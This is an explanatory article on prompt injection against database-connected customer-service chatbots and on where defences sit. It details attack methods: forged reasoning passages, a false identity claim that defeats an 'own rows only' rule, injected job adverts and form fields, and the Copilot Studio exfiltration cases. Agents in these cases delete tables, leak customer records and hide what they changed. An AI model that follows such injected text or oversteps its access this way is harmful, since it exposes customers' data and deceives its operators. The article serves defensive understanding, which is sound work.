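# Prompt injection in customer-facing chatbots connected to databases, and how defences are divided between the model and the application

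## How a customer-service chatbot reaches company data

A customer-service chatbot is a program on a company's website or app that answers customers' questions in ordinary language. In older ones, the customer picks a topic from a menu and the program shows the matching help page. Newer ones use a large language model, a program that takes text as input and generates text as output, so they can respond to a question however the customer phrases it.

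A language model on its own has no record of customers' orders, so a chatbot can say where a parcel is only if it is connected to the company's database. That connection creates a security problem. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. It does limited harm in a chatbot that can only recite the returns policy, but it can expose other people's records if the chatbot can read customer data. The number of records at risk depends heavily on how the company has connected the chatbot to the database.

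These chatbots are common, though most of those on small sites do not yet access private data. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched a public archive of web pages for traces of 17 chatbot plug-ins (ready-made chat windows that site owners can add to a page). They found traces on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. In a spot check of 200 sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered. The most popular plug-in, on about 7,600 sites, introduced connections to outside software in February 2025. Two months later, the researchers found 144 of its chatbots using such connections, 42 of them through functions written by the site's own developers for jobs such as order tracking. The study left out larger enterprise platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom.

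### One question, from the browser to the database and back

Take an invented online bookshop with 40,000 customers. Customer 5 has logged in. She opens the chat window and asks where her order is.

Her browser sends the question to the bookshop's application server, the computer that runs the shop's own software. It also sends a token that the server issued when she logged in. The server matches the token to customer 5, which is her session identity, meaning the identity established by her login. Even if she types in the chat that she is customer 6, or the shop's owner, her session identity is still customer 5.

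The server now assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The developer might tell the model that it works for a bookshop, should be polite and should discuss only books and orders. The server then adds the conversation so far, followed by the new question. The model provider's interface labels each message with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the customer's words, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies and "tool" for data that software has fetched.

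A chatbot has to store the conversation history between messages, and where it does so affects how far the history can be trusted. Three of the 17 plug-ins that Kaya and colleagues examined hold a connection open for the length of the chat. The other 14 send each message as a separate web request, so they need some other store for the history. Some keep it on a server, either their own or the model provider's. Eight keep it in the customer's browser, which sends part or all of it back with every new message. Donald (2025) intercepted the traffic of Eurostar's chatbot for the security firm Pen Test Partners and reported in *Eurostar AI vulnerability* that it did the same. Anyone who controls a browser can edit what it sends, so a history sent from the browser deserves no more trust than the customer's question.

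The model processes all this and generates output. Sometimes the output is simply a reply. If the developer has described some tools to the model, though, the output may be a tool call: a piece of structured text that names a function and gives its arguments, such as an order number. The model cannot run the function. The application does that, and it can also decline to. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, breaks the exchange into five steps:

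1. The application sends the model a request, with a list of the tools it may call.
2. The application receives a tool call.
3. The application runs its own code, using the arguments in the call.
4. The application sends a second request, which now includes the result.
5. The application receives a final reply, or more tool calls.

In the bookshop, step 3 is a database query that returns a row or two with the order number, dispatch date and carrier. The server converts these rows to text, adds them to the model's input and runs the model a second time. The model then outputs a sentence telling customer 5 that her books left the warehouse on Tuesday, and the server sends it to her browser.

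The model can reach the database only through the application. The application's code determines whether to act on the text the model produces and what text to return to it. Returned rows enter the model's input through the same channel as all other text. If a row contains a delivery note that a customer typed into a form, the model processes that note along with the dispatch date.

### Three ways to make the connection

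The most flexible arrangement is text-to-SQL, in which the model itself writes the database query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases that store records in tables. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) describe this process on a small job-listings site they built with Langchain, a software library that sits between the application and the model. Langchain fills in a template that contains an instruction to act as an expert in PostgreSQL (a widely used database system), a list of the tables and their columns, a limit on the number of results and, at the end, the user's question. The template also sets out four fields to complete in order: the question, the query, the query's result and the answer. Langchain stops the model once it has written the query, because it would otherwise make up the result. Langchain then runs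 the query, pastes the real result into the template and calls the model again for the answer.

That version allows one query per question. Langchain also offers an "agent" version, which can run several queries in a row for harder questions. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, describes much the same sequence, but with an initial step in which the system classifies the question. Park notes that the database receives valid SQL and runs it without involving a model.

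Text-to-SQL appeals to developers because it lets the chatbot answer questions that nobody planned for. But it also lets the model write any query SQL allows, so the database login's permissions are the only hard limit on what data it can retrieve.

A narrower arrangement gives the model a fixed set of functions to choose from. The developer writes the queries in advance and wraps each one in a function with a descriptive name. *CHOPS* (2024) describes a customer-service system of this kind for a non-profit that runs online physics competitions. The system's developers put Python functions in front of the database instead of letting the model write SQL. They said this was more convenient, because a model handles well-named functions better than complicated tables, and well-organised software probably has such functions already. The design also improves security, but that benefit depends on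 details these reasons don't address, above all who supplies the functions' arguments.

Partly for reliability, OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the application has the order number from an earlier menu, the refund function should have no order-number field, and the code should pass the number itself. OpenAI also recommends a strict setting that makes tool calls conform to the format the developer has defined. This catches malformed calls but not requests for the wrong customer's data, because a request for customer 6's orders has the same format as a request for customer 5's.

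In the remaining arrangement, retrieval, the application searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the customer's question and pastes the best matches into the model's input before the model runs. The search usually matches meaning rather than exact words. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. In their own test set-up, Kaya and colleagues loaded 35 product pages from a water-bottle shop, cut into overlapping chunks of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some plug-ins skip the search and copy a whole document, or the page the visitor is looking at, straight into the input.

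Retrieval suits questions with the same answer for everybody, such as how long delivery takes. Eurostar's chatbot worked this way. The server's responses listed pages from the public help site with a search score, and Donald extracted the system prompt but no other customer's data. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that Eurostar maintained customer data was never at risk. Donald worried about what would happen once the company gave the same chatbot access to accounts. A company can also make customer data retrievable unintentionally if it adds old support tickets to the document collection, because a similarity search does not filter tickets by customer.

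Plenty of chatbots combine these. The bookshop could use retrieval for its returns policy and a function for order status.

### The service account and the session identity

To query the database, the server must first log in with its own username and password, called the service account, which a developer stored in the configuration when setting up the system. Customer 5 has no database login, and the chatbot's queries for her arrive under the same name as its queries for the other 39,999 customers.

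This is common practice and much older than chatbots. Microsoft's *Building More Secure Middle-Tier Applications with Azure SQL Database using Row-Level Security* starts with an e-commerce service whose customers all share the same tables and reach them only through an application in the middle. The drawback is that the database cannot tell the customers apart. For a web application that uses one common account, MSSQLTips, a site for database administrators, recommends that the application pass along information about the user.

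On a conventional "My orders" page, the developer's code limits customers to their own orders. For customer number 5, the code takes the number from the session identity and runs a query for orders with that customer number. The database doesn't check whether 5 is the right number, and it doesn't need to, because the customer can't change the query.

A chatbot can break this arrangement without anyone noticing. In Pedro and colleagues' sample code for their job site, the server connects to the database as "postgres", usually the administrator's account. From the user's request, it passes Langchain only the text of the question, with no information about who sent it. In their test application, the connection could read every table and run any kind of statement, so the only restrictions on a query were those the developers wrote into the prompt.

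OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the non-profit's list of common security risks, describes the general form of the mistake, in which a tool meant to serve one user connects to other systems with a generic, highly privileged identity. Its example is a tool that reads the current user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's. OWASP advises that those other systems, rather than the model, determine what a user may access.

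Two established methods carry the session identity further down the path without depending on the model to get anything right. Shopify offers online shops a server through which AI assistants can look up orders, and the server requires an access token that the assistant obtains through an authorization process. A sample application from Microsoft copies the signed-in user's name from the web login into the database session, and the database filters the rows by that name (row-level security).

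### Two builds of the bookshop's chatbot

Suppose the bookshop considers two designs.

In the SQL build, the model writes the queries, and the service account that runs them can read every table. The server puts customer 5's number into the system prompt, with an instruction to look up only her records. When she asks where her order is, the model writes something like `SELECT status, shipped_on FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5`, which returns the correct answer. The model included the `WHERE` condition because of the instruction in the prompt. Without that condition, the database would have returned the orders of all 40,000 customers, since the service account is allowed to read them.

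In the lookup build, the model can call one function, `order_status`, which has no field for a customer number. When the model outputs the function's name, the server's code takes the customer number, 5, from the session identity, puts it into a query that a developer wrote in advance, and returns that customer's orders. The service account may have as much database access as in the SQL build, but the model can't use it to get anything else.

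The designs differ in their reachable data, meaning all the records that the chatbot's tools and credentials could return in a given session. The reachable data is the whole database in the SQL build and one customer's orders in the lookup build. Using a lookup function is not enough to impose that limit. If the developer had let the model fill in the customer number for `order_status`, with no check on it, the reachable data would again include the orders of all 40,000 customers, one call at a time.

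Customer 5 would get the same reply from either build. So would a tester who tried only ordinary questions.

### Who controls which part

Up to five parties are involved in such a chatbot. The model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and usually runs it. A chatbot platform vendor may supply the chat window and the software behind it. The deploying company, here the bookshop, writes the system prompt, connects the data and is responsible to its customers for the result. The other two parties are the customer and the attacker, who may also be a customer or may never open the chat and only leave text where the model will later process it.

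Kaya and colleagues found two routes between the website and the model. With the seven plug-ins made for WordPress, a popular system for building websites, the site's own server contacts the model provider directly, using an account that the site owner pays for. With the other ten, the request goes through the vendor's servers. This saves the site owner some work, but the vendors' dashboards did not show which role they gave to content from the website, so the researchers mostly had to find out by questioning the chatbots. A bookshop on such a platform might therefore not know what its own chatbot's input looks like.

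A defence can be placed in any of three places along the path. One is the model layer, which consists of the language model and its training. There, the provider can make the model less likely to follow instructions from the wrong source. The other two are in the application layer, which covers everything else and which the deploying company builds or configures, often with a vendor's help.

Guardrails are rules, filters or second models that try to block unwanted inputs and outputs. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) applies defences to the customer's message before retrieval, to the model's input as the application assembles it, and to the reply before delivery. These defences all work on text going into or out of the model, and none changes what the database will return.

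Data-access controls are rules outside the model that decide which records a request may read or change. They act at the tool call or in the database. One such control is the customer number that the bookshop's server fills in. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a chatbot that marks off untrusted text before it reaches the model and uses pattern matching to remove secrets from tool results. According to the paper, pattern matching may miss some sensitive values, so the access policy of the system that holds the data "remains essential".

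## What prompt injection is and what it is confused with

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. In the bookshop's SQL build, that would be any message that gets the model to look up a customer other than the one logged in.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. The post links to early accounts by the programmer Simon Willison and the company Preamble, both about OpenAI's GPT-3.

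David C defines prompt injection from the developer's side, as the result of joining the developer's instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's response as if a firm boundary had kept the two apart. The definition above instead describes the text that exploits this weakness.

In direct injection, the attacker types the injected text into the chat. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves it in content that the model will process later, such as a book review or a delivery note, and the person chatting may not know about it. David C's example is a job applicant who has no access to the recruiter's software but hides a line in his CV telling it to approve him.

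### One sequence of tokens

The role labels on messages don't reliably prevent this. Before the model runs, software flattens the labelled messages into one sequence of tokens, with special marker tokens where each role begins and ends. From that sequence, the model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats. The system prompt, customer 5's question and a delivery note from the database are all in the same sequence, because the model has no separate input for commands.

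A model first converts each token into a list of numbers. In most models, a token gets the same list whether the developer or an attacker wrote it, as Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. The model therefore has to work out the token's status from its surroundings. These include the marker tokens, which the model learned during training to take into account, as it learned everything else about text.

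The markers began as a convention among users. Early models continued whatever text they received, so they might respond to a sum with another sum instead of an answer. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), people got round this by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" themselves, and providers later replaced these words with markers inserted by software. A customer can't normally forge the new markers. If she types one into a hosted chatbot, the provider can break it up into ordinary tokens, as Ye and colleagues explain in a web version of their study.

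The markers are therefore real, but they are one cue among many. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

### The role-confusion study

Ye and colleagues tested how much the markers affect the model's internal computation. They took neutral passages from web pages and made five versions of each, using the markers for a different role each time: system, user, tool result, the model's reply, and the reasoning that some models generate before they reply. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the markers around the text from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally for each token. Since the wording was identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only the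 effect of the markers.

They then ran the probe on an ordinary conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct markers in place, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. The style of the text had the same internal effect as the markers, and outweighed them when the two conflicted. In four models, text written like a user's message but marked as a tool result still scored 76% to 88% as user text. The same would apply to a delivery note phrased as a customer's request.

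The researchers used this finding to build an attack. They added a forged passage to each of 313 requests for harmful content, written in the clipped style of the model's own reasoning and concluding that the request was allowed. They tested six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The forgery raised the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) from between 0% and 4% to an average of about 60%, ranging from 17% on the most resistant GPT-5 model to over 80% on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini. Absurd justifications in the forged passage worked about as well as plausible ones.

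Next, a second language model rewrote every forged passage to remove the vocabulary and syntax typical of the target model's reasoning while keeping the argument. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing only the phrase "The user" cut the success rate from 61% to 42%.

That experiment involved no customer data, but a further one is closer to the bookshop's problem. The researchers hid a command to upload a secret file in a web page that an AI agent had to summarise. They kept the command fixed and varied the words around it across 212 templates, some of which included a statement that the text that followed came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least user-like and 70% of the time when the score was most user-like.

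The figures don't establish that mistaken roles cause the attacks to succeed, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once. Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated parts of the study with gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful requests and found effects in the same direction. He then changed the model's activations directly, without changing the text. Shifting them along the probe's direction had little effect on attack success, but shifting them along a direction he had built to change compliance also had little effect, so the test couldn't show whether the probe's direction mattered. Swapping in the activations from the rewritten text cut attack success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. One of the study's authors replied that the paper never claimed the probe had found the exact internal cause, and accepted that other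 explanations are harder to exclude for the rewriting experiment than for the one with the fixed command.

Ye and colleagues wrote that by June 2026 the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust text that resembles their own reasoning, but that they still don't track roles correctly.

### Four things that resemble it

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, which is also the source of much confusion about it. David C has noticed that security professionals with a background in web applications often assume the two are alike. SQL injection is possible when a website builds a database query by pasting a visitor's text into a command. A visitor who types SQL syntax where the site expects a name can end the developer's command early and add another, which might steal or destroy data, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC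 warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* describes.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the command with a placeholder, as in `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`, and the server passes the visitor's text to the database separately, as a value. The database can't run that value as a command, whatever it contains. A language model's input has no equivalent of this placeholder, because the model may treat any part of the input as an instruction.

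Prompt injection and SQL injection can both occur in one chatbot. With text-to-SQL, a prompt injection can lead the model to write a harmful query in valid SQL, and a placeholder doesn't help because the model writes the whole command. In a chatbot with fixed functions, a placeholder ensures that the database treats an order number only as a value, but it doesn't check whose order it is.

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the model's own content rules, such as a refusal to explain how to make a drug. The provider trained those rules into the model, and they apply even when no other company has built an application on it. Prompt injection is an attempt to make the model act against the instructions of whoever built the application. Some attacks are both. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection if it imitates a more privileged role, as their forged-reasoning test on harmful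 requests does. But a model that refuses every dangerous request may still reveal a stranger's delivery address, because an address isn't dangerous content and the bookshop's chatbot routinely gives addresses to the right customers.

System-prompt leakage, in which a chatbot reveals the developer's standing instructions, is one possible result of prompt injection. The Record mentions that attackers used prompt injection to uncover the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Donald got Eurostar's chatbot to reveal its system prompt but did not reach any other customer's data. How much such a leak matters depends on what the developer wrote in the prompt.

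An over-broad request asks a chatbot to do something it was built to do but shouldn't have been. In 2026, people took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to link a new e-mail address. Willison wrote that the case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection. The assistant had the power to link the address and did it when asked, so attackers didn't have to override anything.

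### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C prefers an older idea, the confused deputy, to the comparison with SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges induces to act for them. The bookshop's chatbot could be one, because its service account can read 40,000 customers' orders and each customer is entitled to see only her own.

His argument in the NCSC post runs as follows:

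1. The application joins the developer's instructions and untrusted content into one prompt.
2. The model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. It has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.
3. The cures for SQL injection and similar flaws work because the underlying system handles instructions and data differently. A parameterised query enforces a difference that the database already has.
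4. The defences proposed for prompt injection try to detect attempts, train the model to give instructions priority, or mark which text is data. All of them lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it, so they can make an attack less likely but can't rule it out.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because developers can't fix them the way they can fix an ordinary confused deputy. He writes that there is "a good chance" the problem will never be properly mitigated. He advises developers to assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the chatbot's tools, and to limit those tools with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

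He also fears that companies adding language models to most of their applications will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many sites depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

The first and third premises are hard to dispute. The argument is weakest in the step from the second to the fourth, because a system with no built-in distinction can still learn one. Ye and colleagues could train their probes only because the markers affect the model's activations. That effect is weak compared with the effect of style, but researchers may be able to strengthen it.

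### Could the separation become reliable?

Providers train their models to resist injected instructions, which has made attacks harder. Some researchers also change the model's architecture so that it no longer has to infer where a piece of text came from.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token one of two internal representations, depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. For instructions, the model uses the token's usual list of numbers. For data, it splits that list into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The application decides which tokens are data, and nothing written in the text can change that. The researchers applied this to six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary examples that included no attacks. Models that relied on markers and a written explanation of which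 text was data had an average attack success rate of 45.6% on one collection of indirect injections and 14.7% on another. With *ASIDE*, the rates were 28.1% and 4.9%.

The best results so far come from Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*. Their method changes attention, the step in which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the current one. Many components called heads do this in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token a score, s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Shilov and colleagues label each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template, and add a learned gate, g, for each label:

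weight of token j = g(label of j) × exp(s_j) ÷ the sum of the same product over all tokens

A gate is a number between 0 and 1. If an attention head gives a trusted and an untrusted token the same score, each gets half the weight without gates. With a gate of 1 on trusted text and 0.1 on untrusted text, the split is about 91 to 9. Different heads learn different gates, so the model can still take facts from untrusted text while the heads involved in following instructions give it little weight.

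The method was tested with an adaptive attack, one revised in response to the defence it faces. A separate model learned by trial and error to rewrite injections until they worked. The strongest version of the attack succeeded 97% of the time against plain gpt-oss-20b, 85% against the same model with an earlier training-based defence, and 10% against the model with gates. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the corresponding rates were 99%, 82% and 1%.

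These results are evidence against the claim that training and design can only ever help a little, but they don't make the separation certain. When Shilov and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the model's internals, the gates roughly tripled the computing power needed to succeed half the time, but the attacker still succeeded. The researchers say that no finite evaluation can establish security. In the same comparison, models that used *ASIDE* lost most of their ability to call tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues more generally that if the separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can run an automated search for inputs on which it fails.

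Pant and colleagues claim to have proved that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process trusted and untrusted text together. One part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell from a model's internal representation where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so any overlap at all means some errors. The difficulty is that, for the internal states that control a model's behaviour, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. They also set a very strict standard, under which two inputs with the same meaning must always lead to the same decision about, say, a tool call, however the inputs are encoded. A model could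 fall short of that and still be hard to attack.

Their theorem explicitly excludes models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or that completely block attention from one to the other. The gates in *Heads of Security* don't block it completely, because a gate can approach 0 but never reach it. The theorem also excludes systems where something outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a successful defence based on a new architecture, or the external safeguards that David C recommends.

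A more basic reply is that a customer-service chatbot needs something other than the separation of instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can still corrupt the arguments of a tool call even if the model follows none of the instructions in that data. A customer's message is also supposed to contain instructions. Shilov and colleagues usually treat the user's messages as trusted, along with the system prompt. The gates would reduce the influence of a delivery note containing an injection, but they wouldn't restrict customer 5 herself. The trust labels come from outside the method, as the researchers acknowledge, and the method doesn't check whose records a trusted customer may ask for.

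### A polite request for someone else's order

Suppose customer 5 logs in, writes that her neighbour is waiting for a book, and asks the chatbot when order 20417 will arrive. The order belongs to customer 6. She hasn't disguised her request or imitated another role.

In the SQL build, the system prompt limits the model to customer 5's records. If the model looks up order 20417 anyway, it has followed the user's instruction instead of the developer's. This meets the definition of direct injection, even though the user may be trying to help rather than attack.

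If the system prompt didn't contain that one instruction, the model would still respond to the same message by writing the same query, and the database would return the same row. But the message would then be merely an over-broad request, because the model would not have departed from the developer's instructions. Whether the message counts as prompt injection therefore depends on an instruction that customer 5 can't see.

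The confused deputy concept covers both versions without adjustment, because the chatbot used the service account's permission to read order 20417 on behalf of customer 5, who is not allowed to read it. If the definition of injection were narrowed to disguised or deceptive text, it would cover neither version, even though customer 6's order went to the wrong person in both.

Better role perception wouldn't prevent this. A model that identified every role perfectly would correctly classify the message as a customer's question about an order, which is what the chatbot is there to answer. A filter for signs of an attack would find none. Preventing this requires checking the order's owner against the session identity.

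David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. When customer 5 writes to the chatbot, it should be able to reach only her own orders, however she phrases the question. The bookshop's lookup build already follows this rule, since it can return only her orders when she asks about order 20417.

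## How an injected instruction becomes a leaked customer record

A prompt injection can succeed without exposing anyone's data. If customer 5 gets the bookshop's model to write a query for customer 6's orders, those orders leak only if the application runs the query and the result reaches customer 5.

### The chain in the bookshop

In the SQL build, where the model writes the queries, a leak takes five steps:

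1. The attacker's text enters the model's input. Customer 5 can type it into the chat. Someone with no account could leave it in a book review and wait for a query to return it. The bookshop can keep reviews out of the model's input, but it can't keep out customers' questions.
2. The model outputs a query that serves the attacker. The chain breaks here if the model keeps to the developer's instructions. It also breaks if the available tools can't express the request, as in the lookup build, where `order_status` has no field for a customer number.
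3. The application runs the query under the service account. It could instead check the query against the session identity and decline to run it, or connect through an account that can't read the rows.
4. The rows enter the model's input. Software that inspects query results could hold them back at this point.
5. The data leaves in the chatbot's reply, in an e-mail or inside a web address. The chain breaks if a check on outgoing text catches the data, or if the chatbot has no channel that reaches the attacker.

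An attacker who wants to change or delete data needs only the first three steps, because the damage is complete once the query has run. The chain can also loop. If the returned rows include a review containing an injection, the model may output another query that nobody in the chat asked for.

### Seven attacks on a text-to-SQL chatbot

Pedro and colleagues carried out attacks of this kind on the job-listings site they had built with Langchain. They acknowledge that giving the site's database connection full access was naive, but it let them test how well the model protected the data on its own. They used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and set its temperature to 0 to minimise variation in its output. They ran each attack 30 times, against both the one-query and agent versions where possible.

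Three of the seven attacks used Langchain's standard template, which has no rules about who may see or change what. The researchers asked the chatbot to delete the users table, change one user's phone number and list the table's contents. Each request worked in all 30 runs on both versions. The phone number request was in ordinary English, and the model generated the SQL. Since the template didn't forbid any of this, these were over-broad requests, not prompt injections as defined here.

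The researchers then added a rule that the model must never change data, and must output a refusal word if anyone asked it to. The rule stopped a message that simply told the model to disregard its instructions and delete a table, but not one that imitated Langchain's own format. This second message contained a request to delete the table, a made-up record of the system having already done so, and the same request repeated word for word. The model continued the pattern and wrote the deletion command in every run.

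Two more attacks were indirect. The attacker posted a job advert with an injection in its description, and the injection took effect when another user asked the chatbot about available jobs. In one attack, the description included a false final answer that there were no jobs. The one-query version repeated this answer in all 30 runs. The agent version did so in 60% of runs, and in the others it either left the advert out or listed it with the rest. Every other combination of attack and version had a 100% success rate.

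The other indirect attack was the most serious, and it worked only on the agent version because it needed more than one query. The advert's description contained text that appeared to close the current question, followed by a new task, which was to replace a certain user's e-mail address with the attacker's and then answer the original question without mentioning the advert. The agent ran the update, searched the job adverts again and replied normally, so the person chatting had no sign that anything was wrong. The attacker could now try to take over the other user's account without needing any private data to pass through the chat.

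The researchers added a chatbot to an existing demonstration application, an online bookshop, and reproduced all seven attacks on it. They filled its database with 212,404 books and about two million reviews from a public Amazon dataset. For the indirect attacks, they planted the attack text in a product review, which the chatbot processed when someone asked about reviews.

### Why the "own rows only" rule failed

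The remaining attack targeted a privacy rule much like the one in the bookshop's SQL build. The researchers changed Langchain to insert the logged-in user's number into the prompt. The rule required the model to return only that user's rows and to ignore any attempt in the question to change the number.

A tester logged in as user 1 and asked for user 2's e-mail address. The model wrote a query with the condition `WHERE user_id = 2 AND user_id = 1`. No row can satisfy that, so the database returned nothing. The tester then claimed in the chat to be user 2 and asked for their own address. This time the model left out the condition for user 1, and the database returned user 2's address. The false claim worked in all 30 runs on both versions.

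The server had the correct session identity, but it gave that identity to the model as a sentence in the prompt, and the attacker could add another sentence that contradicted it. The query then depended on which sentence had more influence on the model's output. On a conventional "My orders" page, nothing the customer types can override the identity from the login.

A longer rule might have blocked this particular claim. Pedro and colleagues suggest adding worked examples to the prompt to cover more attacks, but they know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input.

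### The same attacks on other models

Pedro and colleagues also tried the attacks on GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and four models that anyone could download (Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu). For these models, they recorded only whether they could make an attack work, not how often it worked. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run the agent version, so the researchers tested them only with one query per question.

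Both the ban on changing data and the "own rows only" rule failed on all six models. The false answer about jobs worked on every model except Tulu, which was too unreliable to test. The e-mail change worked fully on Vicuna. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address, but then either revealed the change in the reply or repeated the update indefinitely without answering. The researchers couldn't get the e-mail change to work on GPT-4.

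GPT-4 was the most resistant model overall and needed elaborate attack text. For most of the others, the researchers had to simplify the text because complicated instructions confused the models. Attacks partly failed on PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which the researchers attributed to this confusion rather than to the models detecting the attack. A test that uses only complicated attacks can therefore make a weak model look safer than it is.

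All of these models are from 2023, and providers have since trained newer ones to resist injection, so the 100% success rates don't indicate how often the same text would work on a current model. The researchers' privacy rule was also fairly simple. But if the chatbot's database account can read every row, a single harmful query can still leak a customer's record, whichever model wrote it.

### Leaks through ready-made tools

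Fixed functions stop the model from writing its own SQL, but they can still return the wrong person's records. Two security companies showed this on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building chatbots and agents without programming.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of the consultancy McKinsey's customer-service agent. Microsoft had presented the original on its YouTube channel as a model example. When an e-mail arrived, the agent looked up missing details about the customer and forwarded the request to the right representative. McKinsey's version drew on several databases, while Zenity connected its replica to Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the Salesforce system was a sandbox, a separate environment for testing. The attack therefore exposed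 no records of McKinsey's or its clients' customers.

Anyone could start the agent by sending an e-mail to its inbox. Zenity's researchers first got it to e-mail them the names of its tools and the files it could consult. In a second e-mail, they asked for the contents of one file, a list of the staff responsible for each customer account. The agent sent back the whole list, which had about ten rows in the replica, and Zenity estimates that the agent could send about 100 rows at a time. In a third e-mail, they told it to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send them to the attacker's address. It replied with dozens of complete records, as many as fitted into one message, and no employee had to approve or click anything.

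Each tool in this attack had a legitimate purpose. The agent needed to look up any customer, since any customer might write in, and to send e-mail to pass requests on. But an e-mail arrives without a login, so the application had no session identity to check the request against. The bookshop server does have one, customer 5, even if the SQL build uses it poorly.

Zenity sells security products for AI agents, which gives it a reason to make such attacks look alarming. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many are overhyped, but still calls this one "sobering". Microsoft's response is better evidence that the attack was serious. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2025, three weeks after Zenity reported it, rated it critical and paid an $8,000 reward. After Microsoft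 issued a fix on 24 April 2025, Zenity found that its original messages no longer worked, but it maintains that differently worded ones still could.

In the second demonstration, the attacker was the customer in the chat. For Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the company's researchers built a travel-booking agent with restrictive instructions and gave it invented customers and card details. The agent didn't answer when they asked which tools it had, but it listed every action it could perform when they reworded the question to look like part of its own instructions.

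Tenable had chosen an action called "get item", which fetches a single record by its reservation number, over "get items", which fetches several, so that customers could retrieve only one booking at a time. The researchers then asked for reservations 23 to 25. The agent ran "get item" three times and returned all three bookings in one reply, with the customers' card details. Tenable describes the whole test as prompt injection, but this request was not disguised.

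Each call to the action could return only one record, but the agent could call it any number of times, so the limit didn't restrict how many records it could read. The model supplied the reservation number, and no code checked whether the booking belonged to the person asking.

Tenable's researchers also reduced the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. They had given the agent permission to update bookings so that customers could change their dates or number of guests, but that permission also covered the price field. Tenable mentions no fix by Microsoft. Its recommendations are for the companies that configure such agents and decide what data the agents can reach and which fields they can change.

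### Text that waits in a form

An attacker can inject instructions without talking to the chatbot by putting them in a form. On 15 April 2026, the security start-up Capsule Security disclosed two such attacks, which it named ShareLeak and PipeLeak. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes both.

ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio agents that process forms from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within a company. The attacker put the injection in an ordinary form field, such as the comments box. The software combined that text with the system prompt, and the model followed it. The agent then collected names, addresses and phone numbers from the company's SharePoint lists and e-mailed them out. According to Capsule's researchers, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the data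 was still e-mailed out.

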